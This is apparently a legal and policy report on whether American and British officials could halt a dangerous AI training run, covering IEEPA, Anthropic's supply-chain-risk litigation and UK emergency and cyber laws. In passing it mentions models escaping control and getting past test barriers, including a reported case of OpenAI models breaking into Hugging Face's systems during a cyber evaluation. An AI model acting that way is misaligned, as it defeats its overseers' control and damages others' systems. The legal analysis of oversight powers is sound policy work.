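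Courts applied these exemptions to software in 2020, when Trump tried to ban the video app TikTok. He relied on the emergency he had declared in Executive Order 13873, arguing that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, might spread the Chinese government's propaganda or give it Americans' data. The Commerce Department then prohibited app stores from distributing TikTok and prohibited other companies from hosting it or carrying its traffic. The government said these rules governed only dealings between businesses and left users free to share what they liked.

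Two federal judges rejected that defense. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington compared TikTok to a news wire, which the exemption names. He called it "primarily a conduit" of informational materials, as quoted in Law Commentary's *Federal Judge Blocks TikTok Ban*. He also found that the ban would indirectly prevent personal communications, according to O'Melveny's *Preliminary Injunctions Delay Implementation of Commerce Department Orders Targeting TikTok and WeChat*. In *Marland v. Trump*, a suit by TikTok users, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania said the government had ignored Congress's "deliberate insertion of the word 'indirectly'" in its reading, as ASIL Insights (2021) reports. She looked at the ban's effect, which would have been to stop more than 100 million Americans from exchanging material with users abroad.

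The WeChat case is weaker evidence about the exemption. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked a similar ban on WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payment app that then had about 19 million regular U.S. users. The judge blocked the ban because it raised serious questions under the First Amendment. The users had also argued that the ban went beyond IEEPA, but she did not base her order on that claim.

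The exemption would probably protect a chatbot better than a training run. A model's answers to foreign users look like information that crosses a border, as Legion LegalTech argued about Fable 5 in its lawsuit. Training in a single American building involves no import or export. The Treasury's sanctions rules also limit the exemption to materials that already exist in finished form, and a half-trained model is unfinished. The developer could use Beetlestone's point about indirect effects to argue that a halt would keep future information from reaching foreign readers. But she was protecting an exchange already taking place among millions of people, and nobody outside the company is using this model yet.

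### The role of a risk finding

IEEPA does not require a technical finding. The president must report to Congress on why he believes the threat is unusual and extraordinary, why it comes substantially from abroad, and why his measures are necessary. A risk finding could support his case that the threat is unusual and extraordinary and that the measures are necessary. To show that the threat comes substantially from abroad, the government would also need evidence about foreign spies from the intelligence agencies, as it would under the export rules.

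The government can also act before it has finished gathering evidence. In 2001 Congress added a power to block property during an investigation, and the Act sets no deadline for the investigation. The Treasury used this power in February 2006 to freeze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity. In 2009, more than three years later, a judge held that the freeze violated the charity's constitutional rights. If a developer's chips carried a foreign lien, this power would let the government stop their use based on a preliminary finding and ask CAISI for a fuller one later.

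Executive Order 13873 shows how a president can build expert advice into an emergency program. It called for a threat assessment from the director of national intelligence and a study of technical vulnerabilities from the Department of Homeland Security. A new order about AI could give CAISI a similar task, or forbid a halt until the institute had reported, but the president could remove that condition with another order.

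A court can block an emergency order even when a detailed assessment supports it. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described a Commerce memorandum that documented the app's data collection, ByteDance's agreement with a Chinese security agency and the more than 130 Communist Party committee members in its management. Judge Nichols still blocked the prohibitions because they probably exceeded the president's powers. The quality of the evidence would matter more if a court had to weigh a constitutional claim. In the WeChat case, the judge accepted that China's conduct raised serious security concerns but saw little evidence that banning the app for every American would address them. A halt order would raise the same question of whether the measure fits the danger, and CAISI could help answer it by explaining why there was no time for a narrower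 measure.

The developer might never see this evidence, because the Act lets the government show classified information to the judge privately.

### How an emergency ends

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how long the president keeps these powers. An emergency ends after a year unless he renews it, and he can renew it as often as he likes. Casey and colleagues report that some experts consider the renewals a formality. By January 2024 presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA, and 39 were still running, including President Carter's 1979 emergency over the Iranian hostages.

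Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress could not override the executive in this way. Congress now needs a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A fast-track procedure lets a simple majority in each chamber bring the resolution to a final vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). But a president who wanted to keep the emergency would presumably veto the resolution, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto.

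The law also requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2023) explains that, in practice, the chambers have treated this as an opportunity to vote if a member introduces a resolution. Until 2023, Congress had never tried to end an emergency under IEEPA. The developer in the test case has two months of training left, so the first scheduled review would come about four months after the run was due to finish.

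### The test case under IEEPA

The president could issue an order before Friday. After CAISI's report on Monday, he might ask the intelligence agencies on Tuesday for evidence that foreign spies were trying to steal the model's weights. On Wednesday he could declare an emergency and tell the Treasury or Commerce Department to prohibit the developer from using any machine in which a foreigner had an interest. Officials could demand records of the developer's loans and leases to identify those machines. A person who willfully broke the order could face up to 20 years in prison, so the developer would probably comply first and sue afterwards. The company that rents computing power to the developer would have less reason to resist, because the Act protects companies from liability for what they do in good faith to comply with an order.

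In the test case, the order would cover little or nothing that the training run needs. The developer has foreign shareholders, but they probably have no interest in its chips. Its foreign employees do not own the weights they work on. The president could freeze the foreign-held shares or stop the foreign employees' pay, but American staff could keep training on American-owned machines.

The result could change if a foreign bank held a lien on the chips. The order would then fit the Act's words, and a judge might well leave it in place for those machines. The developer would argue that the government was using the lien as a pretext to stop a domestic activity. The text gives that argument some support, because the president may use these powers only to deal with the foreign threat he declared. The president would have a stronger case if the bank had links to a hostile intelligence service.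 The developer could also look for machines without foreign liens.

If the president ordered the whole training run to stop regardless of who owned the property involved, the developer would have a strong case against the order and could get a decision quickly. TikTok asked for an injunction on 23 September 2020 and won one on 27 September, hours before the first part of the ban was due to take effect. Ordinary judicial review would apply, unlike under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

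A company that won in a trial court might not be able to resume training while the government appealed. Two lower courts ruled against the IEEPA tariffs in May 2025, but the rulings were on hold until the Supreme Court decided the case nearly nine months later, and importers kept paying the tariffs until then (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Judges may be less willing to keep an order in force against a single company when the government cannot point to a foreign interest. But a detailed warning from CAISI could persuade an appeals court to keep the halt in place while it heard the case.

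## Anthropic's lawsuits over the supply-chain-risk label

A halt order under any of these laws would probably end up in court, where the government would have to defend its claim of danger. American judges have already reviewed one security finding against an AI developer. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts, and both reviewed much the same four-page memorandum. A judge in San Francisco called the measures "illegal and baseless", but an appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for excluding the company.

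### From a quarrel to a security finding

In his 24 February ultimatum over the contract dispute, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk as well as to use the Defense Production Act. On Thursday 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to drop the company's limits on military use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On Friday afternoon, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to apply the supply-chain-risk label. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which he accused of arrogance.

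Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum with the supporting analysis afterwards, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determination the next day. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the company could hide a flaw in a new version because AI models are opaque. In his view, the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

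Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those that direct military forces. The secretary must find a risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system. He must also consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain this to congressional committees. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

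The other statute, section 4713 of title 41, dates from 2018 and applies beyond the Pentagon. It requires similar findings, but its definition of supply-chain risk covers what "any person" might do, not only what an adversary might do. The supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond, though an agency head can postpone this for urgent national security reasons. Challenges under this law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March.

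Neither statute could stop the training run in the test case. Both concern what the government and its contractors buy, so a developer could lose every federal contract and keep training. Government lawyers said the section 3252 label would not stop defense contractors from using Claude in their other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The threat of a label could still pressure a developer to pause. Anthropic estimated that the label and the related orders could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

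### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin blocked the section 3252 label and both February directives on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

Anthropic's free-speech claim alleged retaliation. Once a company shows that its protected speech was a substantial motive for officials' actions, the government must prove that it would have acted the same way without that motive. The government argued that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have alarmed officials just as much if the company had kept quiet. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years and had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Officials raised a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. The day after Hegseth's determination, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which would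 be unusual if officials suspected Anthropic of sabotage.

Lin read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not a company's open refusal of a contract term. Anthropic had shown, without contradiction, that it cannot see, change or switch off a Claude model that the Pentagon is running, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government had dropped its argument about remote access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, and Lin held that this was not enough even under the most deferential review.

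The procedure was also flawed. Michael had written the risk assessment that the regulations assign to the intelligence under secretary. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but the file contained no discussion of alternatives. The government admitted that no statute authorized his ban on commercial dealings between defense contractors and Anthropic. Lin also concluded that the official reasons looked like a pretext, because Michael produced them one business day after Hegseth announced the result and the government changed them during the lawsuit.

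The government had appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit deferred to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April, Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while they heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. But they agreed to hear the case quickly. They also asked whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

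On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion two to one. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in its systems posed a risk the statute covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He treated weighing a new technology's risks as the secretary's responsibility. The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic immediately on urgent security grounds.

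The judges' questions in May help explain the split. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried about an unpredictable model and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

The two courts applied different statutes, and it is easier to show a risk from "any person" than from "an adversary". But section 4713 also refers to sabotage and malicious functions. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words suggested a narrower set of threats. He seems to have a point. If unpredictability is enough to show a risk, the Pentagon could exclude any AI company, because all of them sell unpredictable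 models.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, and the section 4713 exclusion remained in force.

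### What a halted developer could argue

A developer challenging a halt order could use many of Anthropic's arguments. The Administrative Procedure Act would probably apply to a Defense Production Act directive. Under that Act, an agency's decision is arbitrary if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act's review provisions do not cover the president's own orders. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), it held that a president who exceeds a statute does not necessarily violate the Constitution. Lin relied on *Dalton* when she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers, although she ruled against eight civilian agencies that had carried it out. According to an essay on Notice & Comment, the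 *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, three D.C. Circuit panels have since stretched *Dalton* to block more constitutional claims of this kind.

A president could therefore sign a halt order personally to keep judges from examining its reasoning. The developer could still sue the officials who enforced it and argue that the statute did not allow it, as the importers successfully did in the tariff case. But the developer could not win just by showing that the president had relied on weak evidence, so the quality of the institute's finding would matter less in court than if Commerce had made the decision.

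The government would ask for deference on national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court gave weight to the executive's factual judgments about terrorism but said this did not mean abandoning the judicial role. The D.C. Circuit deferred to Hegseth partly because he was choosing which technology the armed forces should use in wartime. A halt order would instead restrict what a company does on its own premises with its own money. The September ruling is therefore a weaker precedent for a halt than it first appears, though a judge might still regard two months of lost training as a contained financial harm.

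#### Notice and a chance to answer

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to hear from a company before depriving it of a protected interest. In *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, decided in August 2026, the D.C. Circuit held that, unless the Pentagon had a specific reason for urgency, it had to give a company notice, disclose the unclassified evidence and allow a written reply before labeling it a "Chinese military company". Lin applied this rule to Anthropic, along with earlier decisions such as *Ralls*, a foreign-investment case. She thought a reply would have been valuable because Anthropic could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about remote access.

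Officials can act before giving notice if notice would defeat the purpose, for example by letting a suspected terrorist group move its money. In the test case, the government would gain little from secrecy, even if it feared that the developer would copy the latest checkpoint to another country, because it has already asked the developer to stop. The government could disclose an unclassified version of the institute's finding on Tuesday, demand a reply by Thursday and still issue the order on Friday.

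Even if the government skipped this step, the developer might not be able to resume training. In *Hesai*, the court left the label in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure. A court could do the same with a halt order.

#### Speech and code

Anthropic's successful speech claim concerned its public criticism of the government, and Lin did not have to decide whether a model is itself speech. Courts have protected computer code in some cases. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment covers source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

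A halt order would also be aimed at function. The developer could argue that an AI company needs computing as a newspaper needs paper, and cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper. The government would probably answer with *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Court let New York close a bookstore because of prostitution on the premises. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the state's reason was unrelated to them. A halt would be closer to *Arcara* if it rested on a finding that the model could attack power stations than if it rested on a finding that its output contained dangerous opinions.

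#### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. If officials took over the developer's machines, the developer could cite *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), in which the Supreme Court made the government pay for operating losses after it seized a coal mine to prevent a strike. If officials only ordered the developer to stop training, the government could cite the wartime closure of the gold mines, for which it owed nothing. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. The developer could still use its machines to serve customers, so it would probably struggle to win compensation for a two-month pause.

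A compensation claim normally leads to money years later and would not restart the training run. The developer might be able to seek compensation even if the halt was unlawful. In *Darby Development v. United States* (2024), a federal appeals court allowed landlords to pursue compensation for a pandemic eviction ban, even though the Supreme Court had concluded that the agency almost certainly lacked the power to impose it.

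### Would an institute's finding have changed the result?

The Pentagon won the Washington case without a finding from a technical institute. In the California case, such a finding would have helped the government only if CAISI had made it before the dispute began and had identified a danger specific to Claude. The government could then have argued that it would have excluded Anthropic even if Amodei had said nothing in public.

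A finding written after Hegseth's post would have done little to cure the pretext. The Pentagon had one outside document from before the post, a vendor's due-diligence report dated two days after his ultimatum, but Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Hegseth later cited. No report could have changed what he and Trump wrote about the company. The Supreme Court accepted in *Biden v. Texas* (2022) that officials may start with a preferred result, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering its decision. A government that has to stop a training run within days does not have that much time, so it would need test results and a draft analysis that predate any argument with the developer.

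A finding would help more by giving the Pentagon reasons for its decision. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts generally judge an agency by the explanation it gave when it acted. A careful CAISI report would have given the Pentagon one consistent explanation, with evidence that Anthropic could examine and a judge could follow. Lin would also have had more reason to defer to specialists who had tested the model than to an official who was negotiating its price and terms. The report could also have discussed less intrusive measures, such as stricter testing of new versions, which were missing from Hegseth's file.

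An honest report from CAISI might well have helped Anthropic. Its researchers would probably have noticed that the company had no remote access to Claude on military systems. They might have agreed with Katsas and Rao that the model was unpredictable, but the government conceded that other models had the same problem. A halt order against one developer would face the same difficulty if its competitors were training equally dangerous models. The institute would need to compare the developers' models, or explain why the halted training run was more urgent.

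No finding could have given the government the legal power it lacked. No statute authorized Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and expert proof that Claude was dangerous would not have changed that. Lin read section 3252 to require a risk of sabotage by an adversary, so evidence of unreliability would not have satisfied it. In a halt case, proof from CAISI that a model is good at hacking would not make idling chips an allocation under the Defense Production Act or give a foreigner an interest in the chips.

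A CAISI finding that a model posed no unusual danger could seriously damage the government's case. Lin used the Pentagon's own security clearance and years of praise for Claude to question its sudden alarm. A developer would want the judge to see CAISI's report, and an agency that ignored it would risk a ruling that its decision was arbitrary. Commerce could still disagree with CAISI, especially on how much risk the country should accept, but it would have to explain why. If the president signed the order himself, he would not have to give a court that explanation.

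This gives officials a reason not to ask CAISI for a written view when they expect to dislike it. They could order a halt based on another agency's assessment and say CAISI never reached a conclusion. The developer might not know that contrary test results existed, and a judge would usually see only the file the government compiled.

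## Emergency and national security powers in the United Kingdom

In the British version of the test case, AISI reports the danger and the training run is in a British data centre. Ministers have one law broad enough to cover almost any danger, though no government is known to have used it. They also have narrower laws written for takeovers, exports and communications networks. Parliament has nearly finished work on another power, which would cover large data centres directly.

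### The Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the government make emergency regulations that take effect before Parliament votes on them. Normally the King makes them on ministers' advice. If arranging that would cause a serious delay, the prime minister or another senior minister can make them alone.

Whoever makes the regulations must be satisfied that an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur", that new rules are necessary to prevent or control it, and that the need is urgent. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare can mean deaths, injuries, damaged property, or disruption to energy, money, communications or transport.

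Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They can ban specified activities, confiscate property with or without compensation, override other laws and let an official issue spoken orders. Ministers could therefore forbid anyone to train a model at a named data centre, or take control of the machines. They would not have to describe the halt as an allocation of resources or find a foreign interest in the chips, as an American president might have to.

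Under the Act, the regulations must be proportionate and compatible with human rights, and they cannot ban strikes or conscript anyone. They can create only minor offences, punishable by up to three months in prison, so a minister who expected defiance might prefer to seize the machines. The government must also appoint an emergency coordinator for each region the regulations cover, even if they concern a single building.

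Part 1 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* also lets ministers give urgent written directions, which last up to 21 days. They can give them only to organisations that the Act lists for emergency planning, such as councils, emergency services, and electricity and water companies. AI developers are not on the list, so ministers could not use this power to make one stop training.

### Is a half-trained model an emergency?

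AISI's finding could fit the Act's list of harms fairly easily. A model that can break into power stations' control systems threatens the energy supply, and one that can help someone make a pathogen threatens lives. If AISI warned that a model might escape its developer's control, it would need to explain what damage could follow.

The timing requirement is harder to meet. If the emergency is a future cyberattack, it is probably not "about to occur" while the model is unfinished and the developer has no plans to release it. The developer would first have to finish the model, and someone would then have to obtain it and decide to misuse it, which could take months.

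A government lawyer would do better to argue that the emergency is already occurring. The Act covers a "situation" that threatens serious damage, and a situation qualifies if it may cause one of the listed harms. On this reading, the dangerous model is itself the emergency, even before anyone misuses it. The Scottish Government's guidance says ministers can use the powers before an expected emergency to prevent or limit it.

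The developer would object, fairly, that this reading would make every chemical plant and high-security laboratory a permanent emergency. But the Act also requires necessity and urgency. A training run might create an urgent need for new rules if AISI had evidence that something could go wrong within weeks, whereas a chemical plant that follows its existing safety rules does not.

AISI would therefore need to explain how the model could cause harm before the run ends. For example, the model might have internet access during reinforcement learning, its weights might be poorly protected, or the developer might already be using checkpoints to write software. Such evidence would probably be enough for emergency regulations. If the danger would begin only when the developer released the model, ministers would have time to ask Parliament for a new law, and a court might well doubt that emergency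 regulations were necessary.

British judges would probably be cautious about overruling ministers on whether an emergency exists. In *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), a challenge to the detention without trial of foreign terrorism suspects, eight of the nine law lords declined to overturn the government's view that there was an emergency. The court still ruled against the detentions because they were disproportionate and discriminated against foreigners. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights, hearing the same case, said a state need not wait for disaster to strike before acting. Ministers would cite both rulings, although they applied human rights law, which uses a different test from the 2004 Act.

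### Thirty days at a time

A minister could make the regulations by Wednesday, before the Friday deadline. The minister would then have to put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they would lapse seven days later unless both Houses approved them. Parliament could also amend them. If either House was not sitting, its Speaker might have to recall it.

Even with Parliament's approval, the regulations would expire after 30 days. The developer, with two months of training left, could then restart the machines and finish the model. Ministers could make new regulations, but they would have to show again that the need was urgent and win another vote. The Act is better suited to pausing a training run while Parliament considers a permanent law than to stopping it permanently.

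Governments have been reluctant to use Part 2. The Cabinet Office's call for views ahead of a 2027 review, *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review*, describes it as a last resort. Ministers did not use it even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Instead, they imposed lockdowns under a 1984 public health law and took the Coronavirus Act through Parliament in less than a week. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that lawyers doubted whether the 2004 Act applied, because the government had known about the virus for some time.

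The Act does not exclude emergencies that ministers foresaw, so that advice may have been too cautious. The advice still matters for AI because AISI has been warning about the technology for years, and its directors wrote to the prime minister about it in November 2026. A developer could argue that ministers had enough time to pass ordinary legislation, and the government would answer that it learned of this particular danger on Monday.

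Ministers may also prefer a new Act because British courts do not strike down Acts of Parliament, whereas they can strike down emergency regulations that breach human rights or exceed the powers in the 2004 Act. Parliament passed the 2025 steel law in one day, and a government with a solid majority could pass an Act halting AI training almost as quickly.

If ministers had neither emergency regulations nor a new law, they would struggle to rely on the royal prerogative instead, because Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already covers emergencies. Under the *De Keyser* ruling, they would probably have to use Part 2 and accept its conditions.

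### The National Security and Investment Act

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the government review, block or undo deals that threaten national security. It covers both British and foreign buyers. A review starts from a "trigger event", in which someone gains control of a company or an asset. For a company, this usually means acquiring more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, or enough influence to shape its policy. For an asset, it means acquiring a right to use it, or to use it more than before. Assets include land, equipment, software and valuable information.

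A minister who reasonably suspects that a deal creates a security risk can "call it in" for review. The review takes up to 30 working days, and the minister can extend it by another 45. Meanwhile, the minister can make an interim order to stop the parties from undermining the review. If the minister finds that the deal creates a security risk and that a final order is necessary and proportionate, they can make one requiring people to do, or not do, particular things. Breaking an order can lead to up to five years in prison.

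In-house training does not normally count as a trigger event, because the developer creates the weights rather than acquiring them from someone else. A government lawyer might argue that the company acquires rights in the weights as they come into existence, but that reading would let a minister review nearly everything a British company makes, which would be a strange result for a law about investment.

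Some transactions around a training run could count, however:

- **A licence of the weights.** If the developer let another company use the model's weights, that company would gain a right to use valuable information. In 2022 the government used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. A similar order could keep the weights away from a partner, but the developer could finish training them.
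- **A new investor.** AI is one of the sectors in which buyers must get approval before taking a stake of more than 25 percent. The minister could block the investment or deny the investor access to technical information. That might leave the developer short of money, but it could keep training for as long as its funds lasted.
- **A lease of computing equipment.** If the developer's rental contract gives it the use of particular machines, the lease might count as acquiring control of an asset. An ordinary cloud contract, under which the supplier decides which machines do the work, probably would not.

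The government's best argument rests on the lease, because an interim order could take effect within the week and might bar the developer from using the rented machines. The minister can call in a deal up to five years after it happened, but generally only within six months of learning about it.

It still isn't a strong argument. An interim order must protect the government's ability to review the lease, and finishing the model would not obviously stop the minister from cancelling the lease later. A final order must address a risk that the lease creates. The minister could say that the developer could not train such a powerful model without the rented chips. The developer would reply that the danger comes from what it is training, and that it could rent the same chips for harmless work. An order would also leave the developer free to train on its own machines.

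The foreign shareholders give the minister little more basis for halting the training. If one of them had recently bought a large stake, he might call in that purchase and restrict what the investor could see or control. To stop the training itself, he would have to show that the stake made the run dangerous. AISI could test how well the model can hack, but it probably could not tell him much about the investor's intentions.

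### Export and telecoms powers

The Export Control Act 2002 lets the government restrict exports of goods, transfers of technology and technical assistance to people abroad. Ministers can add items to the control list. They can also tell a company that it needs a licence for an unlisted item because the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or, in certain countries, to military use. Like the American is-informed letter, this power could let an official quickly stop the developer from sending weights to, say, a Chinese partner.

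British export controls would interfere even less with a domestic training run than American ones. British law has no general rule that treats showing technology to a foreign colleague in Britain as an export. The main exception concerns technology that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction abroad. Unless that exception applied, the developer's foreign engineers could keep working. The developer would need an export licence mainly to copy the weights to machines overseas.

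Telecoms law gives ministers more direct control over companies. Since 2021 they have been able to tell public communications providers to limit or stop their use of equipment from a named supplier. In October 2022 the government gave 35 telecoms companies such directions about the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, including a deadline at the end of 2027 for removing its equipment from 5G networks. A minister could perhaps use such a direction to keep a dangerous supplier's software out of a phone network, but not to stop the supplier from developing it, because the directions bind companies that provide public networks and services.

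Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a national security notice requiring a telecommunications operator to take steps that the minister considers necessary for national security. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve the notice. The Act lists dealing with a civil emergency as one example of a notice's purpose, and it defines operators broadly enough to include many online services. A developer that already offers a chatbot might qualify as an operator.

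A notice could reach the developer within days, and the Act would normally forbid the company to tell anyone about it. But Parliament designed the power so that the government could get help from communications companies, especially for the intelligence services. Shutting down a training cluster that carries no customer's messages would be a very different use. British courts have no major questions doctrine, but they look for clear statutory wording before letting ministers use a general power to override basic rights. A judge would probably expect a power to close down AI research to appear in a more relevant statute than one on surveillance.

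Ministers' statements also count against reading these laws broadly. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told MPs that the government could not require companies running essential services to act against cyber threats to national security (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 43*, 2026). A UK government factsheet made the same point about victims of state-backed hacking. If existing law did not let ministers order an energy company to remove foreign hackers from its network, it probably did not let them order an AI company to stop training.

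### Directions under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), which Narayan was explaining, would close this gap. Clause 43 would let a minister direct companies that provide essential services to "do, or not to do, a particular thing". A direction could ban or restrict the use of goods, services or facilities. The minister would have to consult the company first where practicable and give reasons, but could skip either step on national security grounds. The minister could also order the company to keep the direction secret.

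The bill would bring large data centres under cyber security regulation for the first time. It would cover centres that serve outside customers if their computing equipment can draw at least one megawatt of power, and centres that a company runs only for itself if theirs can draw at least ten. Clusters for training the most advanced models use far more than ten megawatts, so the bill would cover both firms that rent machines to developers and developers that run their own large data centres.

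As introduced, clause 43 also requires a "security or operational compromise" of a relevant computer system, or the threat of one, that creates a risk to national security. A compromise includes unauthorised access, loss of data, and anything that makes a system less secure or reliable. A normal training run involves none of these, because the developer has permission to use the machines and they are working as they should.

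The outcome may depend on whose system is under threat. The original clause refers to "a" relevant system and does not require it to belong to the company receiving the direction. If AISI found that the model could break into a power station, a minister could argue that the model threatened the station's systems and direct the data centre to stop hosting the run. That would be a legal basis for a halt, although Narayan told MPs that the power was for cases in which the regulated company's own systems were at risk.

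The government later proposed wording closer to Narayan's description. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a change requiring the system to be connected in law to the company that receives the direction. The government called this a drafting amendment, but it would matter a great deal for AI because the model's ability to attack a distant power station would probably no longer be enough to justify a direction to the data centre.

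A finding that the model might break out of its test environment would be more useful under the new wording, because the data centre's own systems would be at risk first. OpenAI's models did something similar when they broke into Hugging Face's systems from inside a cyber evaluation. Evidence that foreign spies were trying to steal the weights would also fit the wording, because theft compromises the confidentiality of data on the system. If AISI found only that the model could help design a pathogen, clause 43 would probably not apply.

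Even if the clause applied, the direction would have to be necessary and proportionate. The developer would argue that it could keep training if it disconnected the cluster from the internet or improved its security. AISI would have to explain why those measures were not enough, perhaps by pointing to tests in which the model had already got past similar barriers.

Other government amendments would expand the power. One would let ministers list more companies that provide essential goods or services and then give them directions. A developer whose models run inside banks or hospitals might qualify for listing. In an urgent case, the listing could take effect immediately and last 28 days without Parliament's approval. Another amendment would let the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster give directions. That minister works in the Cabinet Office, where AISI is now based, so one department could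 both assess the danger and order the halt.

The government also proposed "vendor-related" directions, which a minister could issue even if no computer system had been compromised. These could tell a company to stop using another firm's goods, services or facilities if their use could threaten national security. This would be a sensible way to stop a water company from using a dangerous model. In theory, a minister could also list the developer and order it to stop using the data centre it rents. But the government designed these directions for risks that come from a supplier, and in this case the supplier would only be renting out machines.

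In October 2026 the government added a clause specifically about AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause would help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in later regulations. Smith's (2026) *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the clause, says the government could inspect AI companies, test their models and penalise those that refused. If ministers gave AISI the inspection work, it could become less dependent on invitations. Neither account describes a power to stop training.

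None of this was law at the start of December 2026. The bill began its passage through Parliament in November 2025 and reached the Lords in June 2026, according to the UK Parliament's record of its stages. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill's main provisions will not take effect as soon as it becomes law, because the government intends to bring them into force through later regulations, according to *Regulating data centres*, a guide by the law firm Gowling WLG.

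### What AISI's finding would count for

No British statute requires a minister to obtain a risk finding from AISI or to follow one. The institute also has no separate legal existence. Its staff are civil servants, and under *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the law generally treats officials' acts as their minister's. A court would therefore treat the finding as the government's own expert advice rather than an independent finding.

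That advice could still matter a lot. In *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976), the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to get the information he needs for a decision. A minister who halted a training run without consulting AISI would have trouble explaining why he had ignored his own specialists. A detailed report on the model would make it much easier for him to show that he had met this duty.

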